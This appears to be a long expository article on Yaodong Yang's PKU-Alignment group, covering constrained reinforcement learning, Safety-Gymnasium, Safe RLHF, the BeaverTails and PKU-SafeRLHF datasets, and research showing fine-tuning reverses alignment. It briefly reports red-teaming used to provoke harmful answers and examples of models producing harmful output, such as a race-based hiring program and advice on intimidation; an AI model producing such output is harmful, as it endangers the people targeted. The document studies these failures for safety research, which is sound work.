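# Yaodong Yang and the PKU-Alignment group: safe reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF and the study of AI alignment

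## Yaodong Yang's path to alignment and the idea of safety as a constraint

Yaodong Yang is a computer scientist at Peking University who works on reinforcement learning, systems of interacting agents and AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Peking University's profile *Yaodong Yang* lists him as an assistant professor at its Institute of Artificial Intelligence and a visiting assistant professor at King's College London. The profile is undated but credits him with fewer papers (about 70) than later biographies do, so the visiting post may have lapsed. He leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, or PAIR Lab, according to *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. His group releases its alignment papers, data and code under the name PKU-Alignment. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*,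 a biography for a 2024–2025 fellowship, also lists him as chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Yang earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. He worked at the insurer AIG and at Huawei in Britain. The bibliography database dblp lists him at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, under *Yaodong Yang 0001*. He taught at King's College London before moving to Peking University, in 2022 according to AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough*. His research in those years dealt with games and robots. When the group later turned to language models, it used a tool from that earlier work, a limit on harm that must be met while the model is trained toward its other goals.

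### Reward, cost and the multiplier

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts step by step in an environment. Each action brings a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action, to increase the total reward. A language model can be described the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action, but text has no obvious reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies one by having people compare answers and training a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted scores.

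A single score has trouble expressing "no more than this much". Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel and loses a tenth of a point per collision. A route with nine collisions and one parcel still comes out ahead. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two accounts apart. In the definition that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a policy π has an expected total reward R(π) and an expected total cost C(π), both with later steps discounted, and the problem is to

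maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

where b is the limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. The policies that keep every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest reward. No amount of reward makes up for being outside it.

The simpler alternative is to maximize R(π) − wC(π), where the penalty weight w is fixed before training. If w is too small, the trained policy's cost exceeds the limit. If w is too large, the agent gives up reward for more safety than the designer required. The right value depends on how much reward a violation brings, which differs between tasks and is rarely known in advance.

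A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, replaces the fixed weight with one that moves during training. The quantity to maximize becomes

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ held still, then measures the cost of the new policy and corrects the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b)),

where η is a step size. Take a cost limit of 25 and a step of 0.01. At a measured cost of 40 the overshoot is 15, and λ rises by 0.15. At a cost of 20 it falls by 0.05. Ten updates in a row at 40 would raise it by 1.5, so the pressure builds for as long as the violation lasts. The floor at zero ensures that the agent never gains by incurring cost. If the process settles, either the cost sits at the limit or λ is zero because the limit was not in the way. Someone who guessed that final λ could often have used it as a fixed weight with much the same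 result. The merit of the multiplier is that training finds the number.

However, the limit applies to an average. A policy with no cost on nine runs and a cost of 200 on the tenth averages 20 and satisfies a limit of 25. The multiplier also adjusts only after a violation is measured, so agents break the limit while they learn. The method is sensitive to its settings, too. Ji and colleagues report that a high starting value for λ makes exploration safer but can stop the agent from completing its task. They also found that a high step size makes λ oscillate, while a low one slows learning.

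### Many agents, one update at a time

Yang's early research dealt with a different problem. When many agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A hundred agents with ten actions each have 10^100 combinations. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) borrowed an approximation from physics. They broke the value of an agent's action into pairwise terms, one for each neighbour, and then replaced each neighbour's action with the neighbours' average. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the first-order error cancels, and the remaining error stays within a fixed bound if the value function is smooth enough. Each agent then learns its best response to a single average neighbour, however many neighbours it has.

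The paper proves that the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that agents try every action infinitely often in every situation, that rewards are bounded, and that policies become greedy in the limit. It also assumes that every one-step game met in training has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for all agents or a saddle point, where no agent can gain by deviating alone or lose when the others deviate. Yang and colleagues call this last assumption a strong constraint and add that learning seemed to converge in practice without it.

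Their experiments support the idea at scale. In one, each agent picks a number from 0 to 9, and the group earns most when the sum is near a target. Every method did well with 100 agents, but with 500 and 1,000, both mean-field methods learned a good allocation while four rival methods failed to learn at all. The results were more mixed in a simulated battle between armies of 64. Mean-field Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, beat ordinary Q-learning with independent agents. But ordinary Q-learning beat the paper's other mean-field method, so the choice of underlying algorithm mattered as well as the averaging.

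Treating an agent's neighbours as one average neighbour makes sense when agents are alike. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), with Yang as corresponding author, deals with teams whose members differ. It builds on the trust region, a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. For a single agent, theory shows that suitably small updates never lower the expected reward. That guarantee fails when several agents update at the same time, and a two-agent example from the paper shows why.

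The reward is the product of the two agents' actions, which average −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. The trust region lets each average move by 1. The first agent, with its partner at 0.25, gains by moving up to 0.75. The second, with its partner at −0.25, gains by moving down to −0.75. Either move alone would raise the expected reward, but together they lower it to −0.56. If the agents move in turn instead, the second gains by moving up to 1.25 once the first is at 0.75, and the expected reward becomes 0.94.

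HATRPO and HAPPO, the two algorithms in the paper, work this way. They rely on the fact that the advantage of a joint action over the current policy equals the sum of what each agent adds, given the actions of the agents before it. An agent that finds no improvement can leave its policy unchanged and add zero, so the total never falls, whatever the order of the agents. Kuba and colleagues prove this steady improvement for teams that share one reward, with finitely many states and actions and with policies that give every action at least some small probability. The algorithms do not require agents to share one set of parameters, which can limit the reward they achieve. In a game where half the team must choose 0 and the other half 1, ten agents forced to use identical policies achieve at most 1/512 of the possible reward.

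The theorem applies to an idealized procedure, which HATRPO and HAPPO approximate. HATRPO replaces the theoretical penalty with a hard cap on the size of the update, and HAPPO clips the change in action probabilities. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) narrowed the gap between the theorem and the two algorithms by showing that both are cases of a more general framework, so the framework's properties hold for the objectives they optimize.

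Steadily improving reward does not prevent harm. Ji and colleagues later tested HAPPO and MAPPO on a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, where different agents controlled different parts of the body. HAPPO earned 2.8 times as much reward as MAPPO, but its safety cost was 430, compared with 159 for MAPPO and a cost limit of 25.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), whose first author is Shangding Gu, adds the limits. The agents still share one reward, but each now has its own costs and limits on them. In MACPO, the algorithm the paper is named after, agents update in turn. Each looks for the step that most increases the estimated reward within both the trust region and the cost limits. If no step satisfies both, the agent takes one that only lowers cost. A second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. The paper's theory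 guarantees that reward never falls and that the limits hold at every iteration of training.

That guarantee also applies only to the idealized procedure. According to *SafeDiSTL* (2026), MACPO's actual training estimates costs from samples, replaces curved functions with local approximations and searches for a step only a finite number of times, so the limits may not hold on every run. MACPO also requires a lot of computation, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey that Gu and Yang wrote with others. The same review reports that CMIX, by contrast, kept within multi-agent limits in its experiments but had no theoretical analysis of safety.

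### Safety-Gymnasium

The group built Safety-Gymnasium to test how well these guarantees hold in practice. It is a collection of simulated tasks in which the agent receives reward and cost as separate numbers. A robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box, press buttons or run. It incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area, touches a pillar or knocks over a vase. In the speed tasks, the cost is 1 for each step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. Another set of tasks, built on the group's earlier Bi-DexHands simulation of two robotic hands, imposes a cost when a finger joint bends beyond 10 degrees, although it can physically reach 20.

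Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode (one run of the task). An algorithm violates the limit if its average cost over the evaluation runs is higher than that, so single accidents are allowed. The table shows their results for a simple robot that moves around a plane from goal to goal.

| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 26.32 | 48.20 |
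| PPO-Lag | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 12.46 | 37.62 |
| CPPO-PID | multiplier steered by a PID controller | 8.15 | 26.31 |
| TRPO-Lag | trust region with a multiplier | 18.99 | 22.87 |
| CPO | solves for a step within the limit | 20.52 | 27.44 |
| PCPO | takes a step, then projects it back toward the limit | 18.79 | 20.48 |

Among the algorithms that stayed within the limit, TRPO-Lag did best, with 72 percent of PPO's reward at less than half of PPO's cost. PPO-Lag uses the same kind of multiplier but failed, so the multiplier alone does not decide the outcome. Four of the eight constrained algorithms in the full comparison broke the limit on this task, which is among the easier ones.

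On a harder level, where a car-like robot faces more obstacles, PPO had a reward of 31.59 and a cost of 216. Among the algorithms that kept cost under the limit of 25, the best reward was 3.28, about a tenth as much. With a four-legged robot on the same level, all eight constrained algorithms stayed within the limit, with costs between 0 and about 3, but none earned a reward above 0.28, compared with PPO's 42. An agent that does very little rarely hits anything, so a low cost means little unless the reward is considered too.

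The multiplier looks better on the speed tasks, where PPO-Lag cut cost by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent relative to PPO. Some of that loss of reward is unavoidable, since the tasks reward going fast. PPO-Lag still exceeded the cost limit on one of the six robots, a simulated swimmer, with a cost of 27.68.

The multi-agent results fit the theory poorly. MACPO, the algorithm with the guarantee at every iteration, ended above the cost limit on four of eight speed tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian did so on one, and earned more reward than MACPO on five of the eight. Most of MACPO's violations were modest, with costs between 26 and 33, which is about what one would expect from a method that aims at the limit using imperfect estimates. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually ended with costs near zero, but its one violation was large, with a cost of 60.

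Ji and colleagues saw a related pattern during single-agent training. PPO-Lag swung between very unsafe and very cautious behaviour, while CPO stayed closer to the limit. A PID controller damps the swings by responding to the current overshoot, the accumulated past overshoot and how fast the overshoot is changing. On average this reduced the time spent far above the limit, but it does not work reliably. With the car robot on the easier goal task, CPPO-PID finished with a cost of 62 and a reward of 1, both worse than PPO with no constraint. dblp lists a January 2026 paper by Mingxu Zhang, Yang and others on another way to control the multiplier.

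*SafeDreamer* (2023), with Weidong Huang as first author, trains an agent that learns a world model, a simulation of its surroundings that it can use to plan. Planning is attractive for safety because the agent can estimate the cost of an action before taking it, whereas a multiplier responds to costs already incurred. The experiments used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including the goal task in the table, and gave the agent front and rear camera views. The group also released its algorithms in SafePO, the software library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium, and in OmniSafe, a broader toolkit for safe reinforcement learning research.

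All of this evidence comes from simulation, and Ji and colleagues caution that it may not transfer to complex real settings. They also note that their constraints leave out most of the concerns that arise when people and AI systems work together, a gap that matters more for what the group did next. A simulator can count exactly how many steps exceed a speed limit, but harm in a written answer can't be counted this way, so the group had to train a model to measure it before they could limit it in Safe RLHF.

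## Safe RLHF: judging helpfulness and harm separately

Safe RLHF is the group's method for making a language model as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) explains the method using the example of a user who asks for help becoming a serial killer. One answer refuses, and the other starts to describe the planning and patience required. An annotator judging only helpfulness should prefer the second answer, because it does what the user asked, while one judging only harm should prefer the refusal. An annotator who must pick one overall winner has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and annotators will weigh them differently.

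Safe RLHF therefore trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. The language model then learns to maximize reward under a limit on cost, as in the group's work on simulated robots. The approach assumes that people can judge helpfulness and harm separately, that harm has a threshold, and that limiting average cost controls harm. The evidence is reasonably good for the threshold, mixed for the separate judgments, and weakest for the limit on average cost.

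### Two judgments of the same answer

Annotators first check a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, terrorism and child abuse. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Because annotators judge the question and answer together, a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe. They then rank several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Under the guidelines, they ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a detailed crime plan ranks above a vague one.

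For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) originally had annotators label and rank in a single pass, and they rejected every batch for two weeks. The annotators and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer is harmful and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. Switching to two stages raised agreement by about 15 percent. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent. Some of that increase reflects how well the annotators learned the researchers' standards, since the project accepted only batches with at least 90 percent agreement.

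Agreement among the annotators themselves was lower. In BeaverTails they agreed on 81.68 percent of safety labels, but on only 62.39 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91 percent of harmlessness comparisons. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50 percent agreement. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of separate judgments more directly. Their annotators agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, compared with 61.65 percent when they gave one overall preference. Separate judgments raised agreement a little in that test, but agreement on the separate comparisons in BeaverTails was about as low as on the single overall preference.

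The two judgments also overlap. The BeaverTails guidelines rank a refusal with advice and legal facts as safer than a bare refusal, so the harmlessness ranking partly reflects helpfulness. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can struggle with dimensions that researchers have separated artificially.

The group followed BeaverTails with a second dataset, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe.

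| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Safety labels | 333,963, covering 99,734 unique question–answer pairs | 265,000 question–answer pairs |
| Comparisons | 361,903 for each of the two rankings | 166,800, with both separate and overall preferences |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | minor, moderate, severe |
| Annotators | 70 | 28 |

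Most of the BeaverTails prompts came from existing collections of questions written to provoke harmful answers. For PKU-SafeRLHF, language models wrote 77.6 percent of the prompts, and GPT-4 suggested a label and an explanation for each answer before a person decided. Agreement between the groups of people involved, from annotators to researchers, ranged from 83.8 to 88.2 percent, and their agreement with GPT-4 ranged from 82.3 to 86.2 percent. People who have read the same suggestion tend to agree with it and with each other, which may partly explain why these figures are higher than those for BeaverTails.

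PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of preference for the same answers, so models trained on each can be compared. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it was trained from.

| Starting model | Measure | BeaverTails, separate | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
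| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on separate preferences did better every time, although Alpaca1's gain in harmlessness was negligible. The training method also differed, because only the models with separate preferences used Safe RLHF. In all six rows, models trained on overall preferences from the new dataset did better than those trained on separate preferences from the old one. Better data seems to have mattered at least as much as separate judgments.

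Other researchers soon began using the data. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 BeaverTails examples and treated the released reward and cost models as the true measure of helpfulness and harm. *Suan* (2026), on safety training, cites BeaverTails, and *PoEM* (2026), on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, cites PKU-SafeRLHF.

### A zero point for harm

The reward model learns from pairs in which annotators found answer y_w more helpful than y_l. Its loss, averaged over all pairs, is

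L_R = −log σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model scores the preferred answer further above the other. Only the difference counts. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of zero has no particular meaning.

A limit needs a meaningful zero. In the cost model's loss, y_w is the more harmful answer, and each answer also has a sign s, which is +1 if annotators labelled it harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless:

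L_C = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l)).

The first term compares the two answers, as in the reward model, and the other two classify each answer as harmful or harmless. For a harmful answer, the classification term adds about 0.05 to the loss if the cost is +3 and about 3.05 if it is −3. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret this as comparing each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

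They tested the idea by training a cost model without the classification terms. It predicted the safety label correctly only 55.4 percent of the time, and the costs of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could usefully separate them. With the terms, accuracy was 95.62 percent, though it fell to about 85 percent in the two later rounds of training. Ji and colleagues later found that the zero point of their PKU-SafeRLHF cost model matched the boundary between safe and unsafe in people's safety grades.

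The model can learn a threshold, but people have to decide where to set it. The BeaverTails guidelines treat strong opinions on political controversies as unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF has a category for endangering national security that includes subverting the government and splitting the country. It lists organizing an unauthorized medium-sized protest as moderate harm. A developer elsewhere might classify such content differently, and would need new labels to do so.

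### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues start from a strict requirement: maximize expected reward while C(y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They then replace it, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible answers. The version they train with uses two averages,

J_R = average reward and J_C = average cost + d,

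and requires only that J_C ≤ 0. The number d is a safety margin. A Lagrange multiplier turns this into

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_R + λJ_C,

where θ stands for the language model's parameters and λ adjusts during training, as it did for the simulated robots.

The weakest step in the argument is replacing a limit on every answer with a limit on the average. If 90 percent of a model's answers have a cost of −2 and 10 percent have a cost of +8, the average is −1. With d = 0, the model satisfies the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. Setting d = 1.5 gives J_C = +0.5, which violates the limit, so λ starts to rise.

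However, the model can meet a larger margin either by giving fewer harmful answers or by making its harmless answers score even lower. If the harmless 90 percent moved from −2 to −5, the average would be −3.7. That satisfies even the margin of 3 that Dai and colleagues used in their second and third rounds, though one answer in ten would still be harmful. The margin makes harm less likely in practice but does not cap the share of harmful answers, so checking whether the method worked requires counting them.

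### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters built on Meta's first LLaMA. They ran three rounds of training and named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke the latest model into giving harmful answers, and added the prompts that worked to the training prompts. Beaver-v1 wrote a program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official, but Beaver-v3 refused the same request.

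Annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Helpfulness also improved. The table shows the gains in Elo points, a rating scale based on wins in head-to-head comparisons, and the win rates that such gaps would normally imply.

| Beaver-v3 compared with Alpaca-7B | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
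| Helpfulness | +364 (about 89% wins) | +245 (about 80%) |
| Harmlessness | +238 (about 80%) | +268 (about 82%) |

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on the direction of the change, and the drop in harmful answers is too large for noisy labels to explain. But the GPT-4 ratings don't measure harm alone, because the instructions for rating harmlessness included a request for more helpful information once an answer was safe. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so they resembled the training prompts. All the conversations were a single turn.

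The safety of a language model's answers also depends on how randomly it chooses each word. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF model gave some unsafe answers at a common level of randomness. In one, it advised a mafia boss to protect his reputation with intimidation and threats. When they reduced the randomness almost to zero, so that the model nearly always chose the most likely word, its answers were much safer. A model whose most likely answer is safe can still give a harmful one if users ask often enough.

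To show that the multiplier was worth having, Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This evidence is useful but limited. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the paper's first version, identifies GPT-4 as the judge, and the team tested no weights between 2 and 5, where a good fixed weight might lie.

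These are 2023 results on a model far weaker than those in use in 2026. They show that the method could make a poorly protected model much safer without making it less helpful, but not how much it would improve a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

### Cost, stability and guarantees

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, call this kind of training expensive and often unstable. They cite a source for this claim but do not measure either problem. Dai and colleagues provide some support for it, reporting costs of about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment, though each round of training took only 10 to 20 hours.

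Their alternative, C-DPO, drops reinforcement learning. It holds λ fixed, uses reward minus λ times cost to decide which answer in each pair is better, and trains the language model directly on those preferences. It then adjusts λ and repeats. It still needs a reward model and a cost model, so it reduces the work of training but not of annotation.

On BeaverTails prompts, Beaver-v1 had an average reward of 0.39 and an average cost of −11.64. C-DPO with λ = 1 had a reward of 2.90 and a cost of −9.47, making it considerably more helpful but slightly less safe. But C-DPO started from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 from the older Alpaca-7B, so the better starting model may explain some or all of the difference.

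Liu and colleagues prefer the version with λ = 0.4, which had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, just within their limit of zero. Its costs varied widely, with a reported spread of 16.70. If they followed a bell curve, more than two answers in five would have a cost above zero, but the model would still satisfy the limit because the limit applies only to the average.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues object that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of meeting even the average limit. They train under a stricter rule, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay within the limit. They then test the model on prompts held back from training. If the test can't establish with the chosen confidence that the average cost is within the limit, the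 procedure returns no model. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, they report that the method produces safe models with high probability and improves on earlier methods in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The test addresses uncertainty about the average cost, but a model could pass it and still give some harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues also leave out the classification terms when they train their cost model. That is questionable given what Dai and colleagues found without those terms, because a guarantee that average cost is below zero means little if zero doesn't separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

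Later papers added some theoretical guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support, and proves that two new algorithms converge to the best solution. Both allow for conversations that continue indefinitely. Unlike Safe RLHF, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the harm limits, including trial versions used only to collect feedback.

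### Other trade-offs and other kinds of model

Safe RLHF fixes its limit on harm before training. *Panacea* (2024), which Yang co-wrote, instead trains a single model that can adapt to whatever weights the user gives to different goals, without further training. For each set of weights, it aims for a Pareto-optimal result, where no goal can improve unless another gets worse. In experiments with up to ten goals, Panacea consistently outperformed the methods it was compared with.

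This works well for preferences on which people reasonably differ, such as whether answers should be short or detailed. It works less well for harm, because a user who gives safety almost no weight would get a model that is optimal for that choice but dangerous. The two ideas could be combined by setting a fixed limit on harm and letting users choose freely among the policies that stay within it.

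The group has also extended Safe RLHF beyond text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text, and the paper describes this as the first comprehensive framework for multimodal safety alignment. SafeSora is a dataset of human preferences about AI-generated videos, with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Align-Anything is a software framework for training models on human feedback across text, images, audio and video.

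SafeVLA applies constrained training to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *VLSA* (2025) acknowledges that such training improves safety, but objects that nothing enforces a hard boundary once the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limits on expected total cost often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. Its method instead learns which situations the robot can still safely get out of. The robot pursues its task while it is in those situations and concentrates on recovering when it is close to leaving them. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this cut safety cost by 57 percent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

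## How far alignment training reaches and whether it lasts

Safe RLHF learns from a few hundred thousand human judgments, but users can ask a language model anything, so the training has to generalize to answers no annotator saw. Its effects also have to last through later training, because companies and users often adapt finished models to new tasks. PKU-Alignment found a way to make the training generalize somewhat better from the same number of comparisons. Its results on whether alignment lasts are more worrying, because modest amounts of further training reversed much of the alignment in the open models it tested.

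### Answers that nobody compared

In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a network of possible answers to describe how a reward model generalizes. Two answers are linked if an annotator compared them or if the pretrained model already treats them as similar. To judge two answers that nobody compared, the reward model in effect follows a path of links between them. Suppose answer A resembles B, an annotator preferred B to C, and C resembles D. The path suggests that A is better than D, but every link adds uncertainty. If the three links have independent errors with variances 1, 2 and 1, the estimated difference between A and D has a variance of 4.

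Qiu and colleagues prove that if this uncertainty shrinks to zero for all pairs as the dataset grows, suitable reinforcement learning produces a language model whose answers match the preferences behind the data. Real datasets are finite, so it matters how fast the uncertainty shrinks, and that depends partly on how the answers were generated. In the usual chain-shaped data, the model writes each answer independently from start to finish. In tree-shaped data, answers share an opening and then branch. A tree that splits in two at three successive points gives eight answers, some of which differ only in their last part.

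According to the theory, trees reduce uncertainty faster than chains when the task is very diverse and comparisons are scarce. With ample data on the same kind of task, chains do better, and on less diverse tasks the two are equivalent in the long run. The advantage of trees is at most of the order of log n / log log n for n comparisons. That is about 4 for 20,000 comparisons, but the formula leaves out an unknown constant, so it doesn't predict the actual gain.

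The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and about 20,000 comparisons of each type per task. Models trained with the tree-based reward model beat those trained with the chain-based one in 74 percent of head-to-head comparisons on conversation, 63 percent on school mathematics and 58 percent on summarizing dialogues, an average of 65 percent. Qiu and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of several answers for further training. As the number of answers rose from 4 to 512, the tree-based model's picks kept improving the language model, while the chain-based model's picks hardly did.

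GPT-4 both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, so the win rates mainly measure how well the models learned GPT-4's preferences, though trees also did better in a separate check against ground-truth labels. The test prompts were new but came from the same tasks as the training prompts, so the results are good evidence of better generalisation within a task but little evidence about generalisation to other tasks.

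An ordinary reward model scores a whole answer with a single number, and training can raise that number for the wrong reasons. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, train the reward model to rewrite rejected answers as preferred ones and to copy preferred answers unchanged. Each word of a new answer earns a point until the answer first departs from the rewritten version, and after that loses a point wherever it differs. When they trained Llama 2 7B for safety, the ordinary reward model led it to give blanket refusals, and its average helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With word-by-word feedback the score fell only to −4.03, and the answers were safer. The method also won about 70 percent of comparisons on a summarization dataset that neither reward model had been trained on.

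### Why alignment might give way first

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. They argue that language models have elasticity, a tendency under further training to return to what they learned in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of ordinary text.

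The argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next word probability p can encode that word in −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training raises the probability of the words in the training data, so it also shortens the code for that data. The length of the code therefore measures how well the model has learned the data.

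The next premise is that all the data share one code of limited capacity. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible texts, which a model can capture only to a certain depth. When a model learns several datasets together, each influences the code in proportion to its size. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment, so it has far more influence on the shared code.

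They then add a small third dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning, and derive how compression of the other two changes. Up to a constant factor,

size of pretraining data × change in its compression ≈ size of alignment data × change in its compression.

Suppose pretraining used 10 million texts and alignment used 10,000. If fine-tuning lengthens the code for pretraining text by 0.0002 bits per word, it lengthens the code for alignment text by about 0.2 bits per word, because the change is inversely proportional to the number of texts. Over a 50-word answer, the alignment loss is 10 bits, which makes the aligned answer about a thousand times less likely. A pretraining text of the same length becomes less than 1 percent less likely. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. They conclude that fine-tuning undoes alignment long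 before it undoes pretraining.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The theorem covers a model that learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them in turn and usually stop using the pretraining text before they fine-tune. It also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. In addition, a higher normalized compression rate means better compression under the formula in the 2024 version, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse. Taken literally, the theorem implies that both datasets compress better after the disturbance. The support for elasticity therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

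### Resistance and rebound

Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. To test for it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets: general instructions, truthful answers and BeaverTails. They saved a copy of the model after each third of the training, then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later copies imitated earlier ones.

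The gap was sometimes tiny. In one comparison the loss was 0.2268 going back and 0.3229 going forward, but in another the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. A simpler possible cause of the gap is that the earlier copies gave more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to imitate.

Rebound means that models with more alignment training decline faster when they are later trained on the opposite behaviour. To test this, the group trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers from BeaverTails, and then on varying amounts of the opposite. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and the cost model from Safe RLHF scored the answers. Models trained on more examples of desired behaviour started with better scores, but their scores worsened faster and ended up worse.

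The decline was steep at first, then nearly levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep part to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the flat part to resistance, because the model is by then close to that behaviour.

The pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. So did versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had been pretrained on more text. The pattern also appeared when the group trained models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, so it is not limited to good behaviour.

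### Testing the explanation

Ji and colleagues tested their largest model, Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters, only on film reviews. Their tests of rebound on safety data went no higher than 7 billion parameters. If the trend with size continued, larger models would be more fragile, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence of how the frontier models of 2026 behave. The researchers leave the exact relationship with scale to future work. The problem is most pressing for models with openly released weights, because anyone can train them further, while the owner of a closed model can control who fine-tunes it and on what data.

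The compression theory may not be needed to explain the results. Ordinary training tends to produce a steep decline that levels off, because a model changes most when its predictions are furthest from the new data. A more thoroughly aligned model starts further from that data, so it changes faster. This doesn't explain why the more aligned models ended with worse scores than the others, but neither does a simple return to pretrained behaviour, which would bring all the models to about the same level.

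The inverse relation is also hard to reconcile with rebound. More alignment data makes the two datasets less unequal in size, which should make alignment less fragile relative to pretraining, but in the experiments, models with more alignment data declined faster. Ji and colleagues measured behaviour scores rather than the compression of each dataset, so they did not test the inverse relation itself.

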